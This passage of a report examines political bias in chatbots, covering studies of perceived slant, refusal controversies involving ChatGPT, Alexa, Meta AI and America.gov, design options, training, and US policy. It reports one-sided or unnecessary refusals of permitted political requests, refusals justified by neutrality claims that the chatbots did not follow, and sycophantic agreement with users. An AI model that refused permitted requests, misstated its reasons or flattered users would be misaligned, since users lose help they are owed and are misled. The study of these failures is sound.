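A balanced answer may also earn trust because it avoids contradicting the user. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, separated these possibilities by comparing three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. Eighty-three students discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot gave an argument for and one against whatever the participant said, another always disagreed, and the third always agreed. Participants then discussed the same question by text with a member of the research team, whom they took for another participant.

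The table shows average trust in the chatbot and the percentage of participants whose stated opinion changed. The trust score uses a seven-point scale and is based on questions such as whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective.

| Chatbot | Trust | Changed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

Participants trusted the balanced chatbot clearly more than the one that disagreed with them. Its lead over the agreeable chatbot was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people prefer balance to agreement. Participants may also have distrusted the disagreeing chatbot partly because it was inconsistent. It was programmed to oppose whatever the participant said, so it switched sides when they did, and one participant called it unreliable for that reason.

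The least trusted chatbot changed the most minds. This experiment created distrust differently from DiGiuseppe and Robison's, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. A chatbot that disagrees offers arguments the user may not have considered, while a warning about partisan bias gives the user a reason to discount arguments in advance. The students were also discussing a fairly abstract question not associated with any party. Song and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to subjects closely tied to political identity.

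Another study used a chatbot for a more sensitive task, helping people decide how to vote, which a cautious developer might well train an assistant to refuse altogether. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) built the chatbot on GPT-4o and tested it with 331 Germans in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users could ask open questions and then respond to up to ten policy statements. The chatbot explained how their views compared with those of the parties they had selected, and users who finished got a ranked list.

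Most users found the chatbot's treatment of the parties balanced, but 9.9 percent thought it presented some parties somewhat more positively than others, and another 1.6 percent thought it presented some much more positively. The further right people placed themselves on an 11-point scale, the more bias they saw. Each step to the right multiplied the odds of reporting more bias by 1.32, so five steps would make the odds about four times as high.

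The sample leaned left, which probably made the chatbot look more neutral than it would to the German public. Only 6.9 percent of participants favoured the centre-right CDU/CSU, which won 30 percent of the vote, and 7.3 percent favoured the far-right AfD, which won 15.9 percent. Each user also saw only their own conversation, and the researchers had no second chatbot for comparison.

A chatbot may seem fair because it flatters the user. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study said more often that the chatbot had reinforced their opinions than that it had challenged them. One interviewee, who had taken its recommendations at face value, realised only in hindsight that its constant agreement should have been a warning sign. An assistant can therefore get low ratings of bias by agreeing with each user, even though this means giving different users different answers.

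### Thirty words or fewer

In June 2026, the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots on 30 political questions, including one about the death penalty. The Post sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The test measured the content of the answers and did not have a panel of Democrats and Republicans rate them.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Gab's Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 7 percent, which fits the earlier finding that readers saw Google's models as the most neutral.

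The chatbots had to answer in at most 30 words, in language suitable for a 14- or 15-year-old. A critic of the test reran it on two of the chatbots and removed these restrictions in stages. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80 | 43 |
| No word limit | 62 | 17 |
| No added instructions of any kind | 34 | 9 |
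| Also leaving out fringe questions | 16 | 0 |

Under the original instructions, the rerun reproduced the Post's results fairly closely, with 38 percent for Claude and a figure similar to the Post's for GPT-5.5. Removing the word limit cut Claude's share by more than half. For GPT-5.5, the other instructions mattered more than the limit. One of them told the model not to give "the essay" a title. Further tests suggested that the word "essay" may have encouraged it to argue for one side, although the difference was within the margin of error. If so, a user who asks for an essay without specifying a side might get a more slanted answer than one who asks a question.

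The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded a question about using the military to conquer territory for resources, which few conservatives would defend. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for such conquests. That argument raises Gemini's score on a count of how often models present both sides, though many readers in both parties would not give it credit for this.

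Under a stricter standard, the rerun found that 73 percent of GPT-5.5's unrestricted answers to the mainstream questions showed some preference for the left, even though most of them seriously considered right-leaning arguments. For Claude, the figure was 30 percent. AI models scored the answers, with some checks by hand, and the perceived-slant study suggests that readers might have judged some answers differently.

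The word limit matters for cautious assistants because caution often shortens answers. A developer that trimmed political replies to lower the risk of controversy could leave room for only one argument. Readers might then see more bias than they would in a longer answer, although nobody has tested this by showing people both versions.

### Balance against a polite refusal

These experiments support giving both sides when a user asks an open question about values. People see less slant in such answers, and they trust them more than answers from a chatbot that opposes their views. But the experiments compared these answers only with other answers, so they don't show that a balanced answer looks more neutral than a polite refusal. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues did compare refusals with several kinds of help, but it measured satisfaction and ethical appropriateness rather than political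 slant.

Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by using the perceived-slant study's method and having participants compare a polite refusal with a balanced answer and a one-sided one. A refusal has no arguments for readers to place on the left or right, so its average slant rating could easily be close to zero. The researchers would therefore need to report each party's ratings separately to show any difference between them. Participants would still only be reading the answers, so this test could not replace the experiment outlined earlier, in which participants make the requests themselves.

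## Public disputes over political refusals

Nobody has run the experiment on political refusals, but several real refusals have caused public disputes that show what critics said when they suspected bias and how the companies explained themselves.

### ChatGPT's poems about Trump and Biden

In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write an admiring poem about then-President Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. A tweet comparing the two responses drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the organization, called the matter "a serious concern".

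Anyone with a ChatGPT account could check the claim. An AllSides editor made both requests on 31 January and got the same result, as AllSides' *Biased AI?* describes. Brookings confirmed it again in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write the Trump poem.

ChatGPT gave different reasons for refusing in two reported exchanges, and either would have ruled out the Biden poem too. In one, reported in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), it said it was not programmed to produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature". In the other, a test described in Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, it said it had no political bias and offered to write an "objective" poem about Trump's legacy instead.

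People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had no rule about Trump and had never trained the model to avoid the subject. One possible explanation was that human raters had marked down inflammatory answers, and that the model had learned to associate Trump's name with the angry writing that surrounds it online. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, thought the disclaimers looked "hard coded" and suspected that someone had deliberately biased the model. Sam Altman said the company was trying to make the default settings more neutral and that this was harder than it sounded.

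The critics were right that ChatGPT treated the two requests differently, whatever the cause. The screenshots could not settle whether anyone had intended it.

### Meta AI and Gemini in 2024

After a gunman tried to assassinate Trump in July 2024, Meta's assistant, Meta AI, told some users that it couldn't provide any information about the shooting. Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that the model had finished its training before the attack and that the first reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories. Meta had therefore programmed it to give a generic reply. In a small number of cases, Meta AI still answered and sometimes claimed that the attack had never happened.

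Kaplan denied any bias but said he understood how people could get that impression, and that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. Critics had no obvious equivalent request about a Democrat to test, since no Democratic candidate had just survived a shooting. But they could point to a second mistake, in which Meta's systems put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump raising his fist because it closely resembled a doctored version. According to Fox News' *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt*, Trump said that Meta's chief executive had apologised, but the apology concerned the photograph, not the replies. The two errors had different technical causes, though a Trump supporter who heard about both in the same week could easily have seen a pattern.

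Google's Gemini also declined to discuss the shooting, under its wider limits on election questions. *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* links the industry's limits to studies that found chatbots spreading misinformation about European elections, which could expose companies to heavy fines. Gemini's limits were so broad that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* could not get it to name Germany's chancellor. The magazine's complaint was about usefulness rather than bias: it asked whether a company's flagship AI tool shouldn't be able to answer such a question.

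Google has since relaxed the limits. Some people did see a partisan motive when its AI Mode wouldn't tell American users who had won the 2020 election. The reactions may have differed because many Americans dispute the result of that election, while Germans don't dispute who their chancellor is.

### Alexa on voting for Trump or Harris

On 3 September 2024, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa replied that it could not provide content promoting a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record" and gave several reasons to support her. KGW, a television station in Oregon, checked and confirmed the difference.

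The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) describes a second post, with nearly 3 million views, in which Alexa gave reasons not to vote for Trump. Trump's spokesman, Steven Cheung, and Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, both accused Amazon of election interference. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham: Amazon Alexa’s Political Bias Is Election Interference*, Graham wrote that many conservatives already believed companies like Amazon favoured liberals and would regard the exchange as "exhibit A".

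Amazon called the responses an error. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives a fuller explanation from an anonymous source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. Amazon's employees wrote fixed replies by hand for certain questions, including the same refusal for Trump and for Biden. In the 43 days after Biden left the race on 21 July, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. With so few requests, nobody had written a refusal for Harris. Software based on a language model, which Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate, answered instead.

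A rule that treated both candidates alike therefore became one-sided when one party changed its candidate. Alexa's mistakes did not always help Democrats. In October 2023, The Washington Post found it repeating the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

Amazon blocked the Harris answer within two hours of the video and later apologised at the briefing. It then added refusals for every candidate and for a range of other election questions, which made the treatment equal but still left questions about Trump unanswered. Cheung told the Post that Amazon would never have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media.

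### The Missouri attorney general's letters

In June 2025, a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The office of Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, then wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, suggesting that their chatbots' answers might break the state's law against deceptive business practices. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last. Another chatbot, which he did not name, had refused to answer.

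Copilot appears to have been the chatbot that refused. According to The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating why AI chatbots don’t like Donald Trump*, the website itself had reported the refusal. Even the press release from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the three that put Trump last, though it still listed Copilot among the chatbots with misleading answers. The letter demanded Microsoft's records on why Copilot had ranked Trump unfavourably, although Copilot apparently never did so.

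Bailey's office did not accuse Copilot of bias for refusing, so the case is weak evidence about how people interpret refusals. It does show that refusing may not keep a company out of a dispute. The other two chatbots, Grok and DeepSeek, apparently put Trump first, and their makers were not among the four companies that received letters. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observes that Bailey was in effect complaining that companies had censored their chatbots too little.

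### America.gov and the 2020 election

In all these cases, the people who suspected political bias were mostly on the right. In autumn 2026, a chatbot's refusal raised the opposite suspicion, that it was protecting Trump.

Trump launched America.gov on Tuesday 29 September and called its chatbot "damn good". The site answers questions using about 29,000 government websites. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the White House's National Design Studio built the site, the General Services Administration runs it, and its underlying models are Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok.

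Reporters immediately asked the AI system about things Trump had said. It replied that Biden had won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232 and cited the National Archives, according to *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026). It also said that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the outcome, that human emissions had caused most recent warming, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Democratic senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the Biden answer with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

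The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot, when asked again about the 2020 election, said it couldn't answer "political questions", and that it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. On Wednesday it told an AFP reporter that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). The day before, it had given the certified 2020 result, which is a matter of official record.

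Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it would stop contradicting the president. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) and the headline on Weissert's report in *Fortune* both presented the change as fact, although neither article established who had made it or what exactly had been changed.

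The refusals were also inconsistent. At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, the chatbot refused to tell a reporter at Axios who had won in 2020, where Barack Obama was born or what happened at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the reporter's article appeared that afternoon, she was getting answers again (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). Reports also differed on inflation. Dale said that the chatbot now refused to say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, while AFP asked a similar question the same day and got a plain "No".

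David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations:

- A factual question about a disputed election may sit on the edge of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers.
- Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently.
- The site may store an answer for up to two hours and give it to other people.

Several users could have received the same stored refusal, so their reports are not necessarily independent. But a single stored refusal could not have lasted from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday morning. The refusals also covered several subjects at once, which fits a change in the chatbot's instructions somewhat better than chance. However, the Arkansas answer and the quick return to normal are odd if officials had decided to make the chatbot refuse, unless the change reached users gradually and somebody reversed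 it after the bad publicity.

The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about its guardrails. The cause of the pattern remains unknown, but Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that it could be chance or guardrails designed to suit the president or the president's party.

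### What the disputes had in common

The table leaves out Copilot, because Bailey's office mistook its refusal for an answer.

| Case | Could people see unequal treatment? | What changed after criticism? | Reason given to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes, it wrote the Biden poem | It wrote both poems by May | Neutrality |
| Meta AI, 2024 | No obvious mirror request | It began to answer | None |
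| Gemini, 2024 | No | Google later relaxed the limits | Still learning how to answer |
| Alexa, 2024 | Yes, it gave reasons to vote for Harris | It refused for every candidate | No promotion of candidates |
| America.gov, 2026 | No, but it had answered the same question earlier | Answers returned within about a day | No political commentary |

The accusation was much easier to prove when critics could point to a mirror request. With ChatGPT and Alexa, they could invite everyone to repeat the test, and neither company denied the difference. America.gov had no mirror request, but people could use Tuesday's screenshots to compare two responses to the same question, and the earlier response showed that the chatbot had the information.

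Changing an AI system's behaviour can fix a problem or raise suspicion. Amazon's quick fix corrected the imbalance and also confirmed that the complaint was justified. On America.gov, the change was a new refusal that came just after embarrassing news reports, so people could easily suspect a motive.

Giving a reason for refusing did not prevent these disputes. Only Meta AI gave none. ChatGPT, Alexa and America.gov each claimed some form of neutrality, but people could see another response that contradicted the claim. The models in the Oversight Board's tests had the same problem when they cited general rules they did not follow. There are too few cases to tell whether refusing without a reason would have caused less trouble.

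### Refusals that never made the news

Journalists report a refusal when somebody complains about it, so we can't tell from news stories how often users suspect bias. The Alexa figures are unusual because they cover the period before a scandal. Users asked for reasons to vote for Trump about 14,000 times in the 43 days before the video, and presumably most of them heard the refusal. The public dispute began only when someone recorded the Harris answer as well. Perhaps most of the earlier users didn't care, but many may have suspected bias and told nobody. Some of the requests probably came from the same people asking repeatedly.

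The 29 million views of the ChatGPT tweet are a poor substitute for a survey because they include repeat views and views by people who disagreed with the tweet or were merely curious.

Politicians may also complain for tactical reasons. Rich Bond, the Republican Party's chairman in 1992, compared attacks on the "liberal media" to coaches who "work the refs" in the hope of friendlier calls later. An opinion article in The New Republic cites his comparison and argues that chatbots are the next target. Graham's and Cheung's complaints about Alexa could be tactical and still accurate, since Alexa did treat the candidates differently, but the possible motive makes their anger unreliable evidence of how an ordinary Republican would have felt.

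These disputes also cannot show whether uniform refusals go unnoticed. *Der Spiegel* was annoyed by Gemini's broad limits but did not accuse it of partisanship, while Meta AI's silence about the shooting looked biased to some people even though there was no equivalent request about the other side to compare it with. Newspapers have little reason to report that an assistant refused both sides and nobody minded, so the scarcity of such stories is weak evidence either way.

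## Designing assistants that people of different politics find fair

Amazon corrected Alexa's one-sided answers by making it refuse questions about every candidate. Amazon could instead have had Alexa make the case for each candidate, or compare them without recommending anyone. Developers who find that an assistant treats two sides unequally have a similar choice, and each option has different drawbacks for users.

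### Four ways to handle political requests

Fisher and colleagues think true political neutrality is impossible, partly because even a moderate view is a political position. They therefore ask how closely eight methods, including refusal, approximate neutrality and what each one sacrifices. The table gives their verdicts on five of these methods. They reached the verdicts by argument, not by asking users.

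| Method | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give a slanted answer and label it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give every kind of user the same answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Match the user's politics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The best case for declining all political topics is that a refusal contains no argument that anyone could call slanted. If the assistant refuses both tax essays, neither side gets any writing from the company. But one side may lose more than the other. Fisher and colleagues cite the argument that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and a campaign with paid speechwriters would miss the assistant less than a volunteer would. Refusals can also withhold information people need, such as when members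 of a minority ask what their rights are. And somebody still has to decide which topics are political, so a refusal policy may be less uniform than it sounds.

A balanced answer that takes no side suits a user who asks whether a tax cut is a good idea. This option has the most direct evidence, since readers from both parties saw less slant when researchers told models to be neutral. Its drawbacks are long answers, weak arguments presented as equal to strong ones, and disputes over which views are reasonable enough to include. Giving only facts can still seem to take a side. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30 percent, the user may think the assistant is endorsing that figure.

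A third option is to help either side argue its case when asked, as someone requesting a tax essay would want. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The person who requested the essay knows it is one-sided, although later readers may not. The difficulty is making the essays for each side equally good.

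Finally, the assistant can adapt to the user. People often like answers that fit their politics, and a socialist and a libertarian may want different things from the advice they ask for. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the perceived-slant study, distinguishes two ways to adapt. The assistant can quietly infer the user's politics from past conversations, or let the user choose a perspective from a menu.

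Hall prefers the menu to quiet inference. As a warning, he cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on guesses about what users want. Quiet inference also gives users different answers without their knowing why, and the mismatched screenshots make people suspicious.

Hall built a rough prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers versions from several named political perspectives. He admits that few users might bother with the extra versions, and that a badly written persona could seem like a caricature. Political groups could help write their own personas, but the company would still have to decide which groups to include.

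A developer can use different options for different requests. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree that sorts questions by type, and they favor partial information over outright refusal when a balanced overview isn't feasible. Anyone can inspect such a tree, so it is easier to defend than unexplained model behavior. It works well for questions like "Where can I vote?" but less well for questions that fit several branches.

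### Refusals worth keeping

The case for refusing is strongest when a user asks whom to vote for. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers led by Stephanie Brandl had several chatbots recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

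Uneven recommendations don't prove bias if the voters' opinions were uneven too, but a model that never puts a sizeable party first is probably matching voters to parties poorly. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) reports a similar problem before Hungary's election, when ChatGPT and Gemini gave unreliable advice in response to sets of beliefs that matched the parties' positions. The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) points out that many people consult voting advice tools only days before an election. That may leave them little time to notice a mistake.

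A rough calculation suggests how much a tilt could matter. In Pew's October survey, 8 percent of American adults used chatbots for election information, and 40 percent of those wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That is 3.2 percent of adults, or 32,000 people in an electorate of a million if voters behave like adults in general. Suppose that a tenth of them follow the advice, and that the chatbot recommends one party to 55 percent and the other to 45 percent when an impartial adviser would have split them evenly. The margin between the parties would change by:

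*32,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 320 votes*

Bad voting advice would rarely decide an election. But a popular chatbot could repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, whereas friends who give bad advice make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

This argument supports withholding a recommendation, which the assistant can do without refusing to help. It can explain where the parties stand on the issues the user cares about and leave the choice to the user. The German chatbot that Zhu and colleagues tested went further and ranked the parties, but its designers had built it for that election.

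Live election results are a second case. On election night, a model may have outdated information about the count, or none. Meta AI had a similar problem after the attempt on Trump's life. An assistant without a reliable live source should say so and link to the official count. This reason applies only while the results are changing, so it can't justify refusing to say who won the 2020 election.

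The third case is targeted persuasion, such as a request for 10,000 messages against a tax cut, each tailored to a particular voter's fears. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a short conversation with ChatGPT could change people's beliefs considerably, so concern about such messages is reasonable. The recipients would not have asked for the messages and might not know that an AI wrote them. A developer could refuse this request from every campaign and still write the tax essay for anyone. It is harder to say where to draw the line, since a campaign could ask for ten essays, or ask for one and have another program adapt it.

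### What the companies' own rules say

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. Under these rules, models should have no agenda of their own, and no topic is off limits in itself. According to the passages that Indicator quotes, the assistant should by default take an objective point of view, which includes describing significant perspectives and giving each one attention in proportion to its support. It would therefore be wrong to give two equally long lists of arguments when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

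Users can override this default, and Indicator objects that this makes it fairly easy to get ChatGPT to claim that aloe vera cures cancer. The same flexibility lets a user get an essay for one side of the tax debate. To allow the essay but block the health claim, a company would have to separate disputes about values from disputes about facts, and many political arguments contain both.

Anthropic has a similar list of ideal behaviours for Claude, which includes not volunteering political opinions, preferring neutral terms to loaded ones, and representing several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". It also includes making the best case for "most" viewpoints, which allows for exceptions that the list doesn't specify. Anthropic also warns that refusing to engage with some arguments fails to respect the user's independence, so by its own standard, caution doesn't excuse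 a one-sided refusal.

One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training is that Claude should discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking a side. Timoneda's audit counts such answers as refusals, so to lower its refusal rate in the audit, a company would have to make its model more opinionated, which is the opposite of what Anthropic wants.

Anthropic's list applies to its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to express their own values instead. Two apps that use the same model could therefore treat the tax essay differently, and a user who knows both run on Claude might blame Anthropic for the difference.

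xAI and Google show why a stated position and a product's behaviour need separate checks. Grok's system prompt has included guidance on treating political topics neutrally, which Hall borrowed for his prototype along with instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Grok 4.3 had the lowest even-handedness score in the May 2026 comparison. Google has loosened its limits on election questions, but AI Mode still wouldn't name the 2020 winner in October. Anthropic concedes that its own system prompt is not foolproof.

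### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Since written instructions don't reliably produce equal treatment, developers can train for it directly. Phan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a method they call Political Consistency Training. It works as follows:

1. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes two sample answers for each political topic, one that leans left and one that leans right. These are the anchors.
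2. Qwen answers roughly 1,000 prompts. About half of them train it to avoid slant, and the other half train it to be helpful.
3. Gemini compares each answer from the first half with the two anchors and places it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). An answer midway between the anchors gets a 3, the best score. Gemini also judges whether the answer has any substance.
4. For the second half, Gemini scores helpfulness from 0 to 5, with refusals and extreme hedging at the bottom.
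5. The training program converts the scores into rewards and adjusts Qwen so that highly rewarded answers become more likely.

Training on slant alone would teach the model to hedge and refuse, because an empty answer leans neither way. Training on helpfulness alone would teach it to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests. To block the first shortcut, Phan and colleagues multiply the two scores for each answer in the first half:

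*reward = balance × substance*

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. An empty refusal scores 1 for balance and 0 for substance, so its reward is 0. If the researchers had added the scores, the refusal would have earned 1 point, as much as a detailed but completely one-sided answer.

The table compares Qwen before and after the training. The first three rows come from Anthropic's paired prompts, which are worded differently from the training prompts. The last two rows come from the researchers' own test.

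| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |
| Answers that mention opposing views | 39% | 43% |
| Consistent tone | 21% | 62% |
| Helpfulness | 52% | 95% |

Fewer refusals can't account for most of the gain in even-handedness. If the even-handedness score is the share of pairs that passed, 18 of every 100 pairs failed before training, and refusals could have caused at most eight of those failures.

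Qwen's own policy preferences changed less than its treatment of requests. The researchers asked it to choose between policy proposals and placed its choices on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scored -9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney +9.5. Qwen moved from -8.1 to -5.0, still well left of centre. So a model can keep a measurable lean and still help both sides about equally. A company can therefore fix unequal treatment without first deciding what a perfectly centrist model would believe.

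The results have important limits. The anchors define what counts as balanced, so if Gemini's right-leaning samples were milder than its left-leaning ones, Qwen would learn a midpoint that leaned left. The topics are mainly American, and the tests use single messages, so they would miss a model that changed its behaviour after learning the user's politics. The helpfulness score averages individual answers, so it can't show whether the model helps one side more than the other.

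A refusal rate of zero is a good result only if the model should have answered every request. The training penalises refusals on its helpfulness prompts, which might also make a model more willing to write targeted propaganda unless the developer also trained it on requests to decline. AI models judged all the answers. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, which guards against Qwen having only learned to write answers that Gemini rates highly, but nobody asked Democrats and Republicans whether the retrained model seemed fairer.

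### Pressure from the US government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and describes ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism as distorting. One of its examples of bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order therefore treats a one-sided refusal as bias, but doesn't describe a refusal that applies to everyone that way.

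In December, the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. The stated aim is reliable outputs free from harmful ideological bias (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Vendors seeking contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*).

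The central rule, which Hall quotes, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A tax essay requested by a user fits this exception. Because the rule concerns judgements in outputs, an assistant that refused both essays would probably comply, while one that intentionally refused only the conservative essay probably would not. OpenAI's definition of bias is stricter because it includes any unjustified political refusal.

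Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to very little scrutiny. A vendor that evaluates itself can choose how broadly to count refusals.

The third measure would reach beyond government purchases. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its argument has three steps, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out:

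- Companies have led consumers to expect that AI systems will try to meet the user's objectives accurately.
- A company that steers its system towards some other objective, such as an ideological one, without disclosing it may be deceiving them.
- Disclosure can cure the deception, but only if it is prominent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough.

The announcement by the FTC (2026) doesn't mention refusals, but the theory could cover some of them. If a company secretly trained its assistant to refuse essays arguing for tax cuts, it would be putting a hidden objective ahead of the user's. An overcautious filter that blocked such essays by accident would fit poorly, because the theory concerns intentional steering. A company that clearly announced that its assistant writes no political essays could cite that disclosure as a defence.

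Critics disagree about how far the FTC's theory extends. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argues that it covers only what companies claim about their models, so a company could openly sell a left-wing chatbot. Moriarty objects that the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in nearly every AI product, even though the agency has rejected such broad theories of implied claims before.

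Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no unaltered, accurate state to return to, because developers make judgements at every stage of training. They compare the policy to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer, and they warn that a future FTC could use the same power against models' answers about vaccines or the climate. They accept that the government may well be entitled to set conditions for the models it buys. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, as Arnold & Porter notes.

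Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, in the FTC's view, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, replies that more than a decade of research on AI systems contradicts the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

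All three measures target slanted answers more clearly than they target refusals. A cautious company could conclude that refusing political requests is safest, and users would then get more of the refusals that already made some of them suspicious.

### Advice that developers can test

The evidence supports five pieces of advice, some more strongly than others. The table separates what researchers or journalists have observed directly from what a developer would have to assume.

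| Advice | Direct evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Check mirror requests | Audits found one-sided refusals, and critics used such pairs in public disputes | Fixing them makes ordinary users less suspicious |
| Give true reasons | Models cited general rules that they didn't follow | A true reason makes a political refusal look less partisan |
| Keep refusals rare | Reasons improved satisfaction when refusals were rare, on non-political questions | The same holds for political questions and for perceived slant |
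| Offer a balanced answer first | Readers in both parties saw less slant in answers from models told to be neutral | A balanced answer also looks more neutral than a polite refusal |
| Test on users from several parties | AI models predicted people's judgements of slant poorly | They would predict reactions to refusals poorly too |

Checking mirror requests takes more prompts than a company might expect. Suppose that an assistant refuses about 5 percent of political requests and the company wants to detect a gap of three percentage points between the sides. With the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, the number of requests needed from each side is roughly:

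*2 × 7.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 830*

That is enough for one overall figure. A company that wanted the same precision for taxes, abortion and immigration separately would need about 830 requests per side on each topic. It should also repeat some of the requests with users who have revealed their politics. It should run the check again whenever it changes a rule or a party changes its candidate, as happened in Alexa's case.

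A company can test whether an assistant's stated reason for refusing is true by looking for counterexamples. If the reason is that it never writes flyers against political leaders, the company can request flyers against 50 leaders. If the assistant writes any of them, the company has to change either the behaviour or the explanation.

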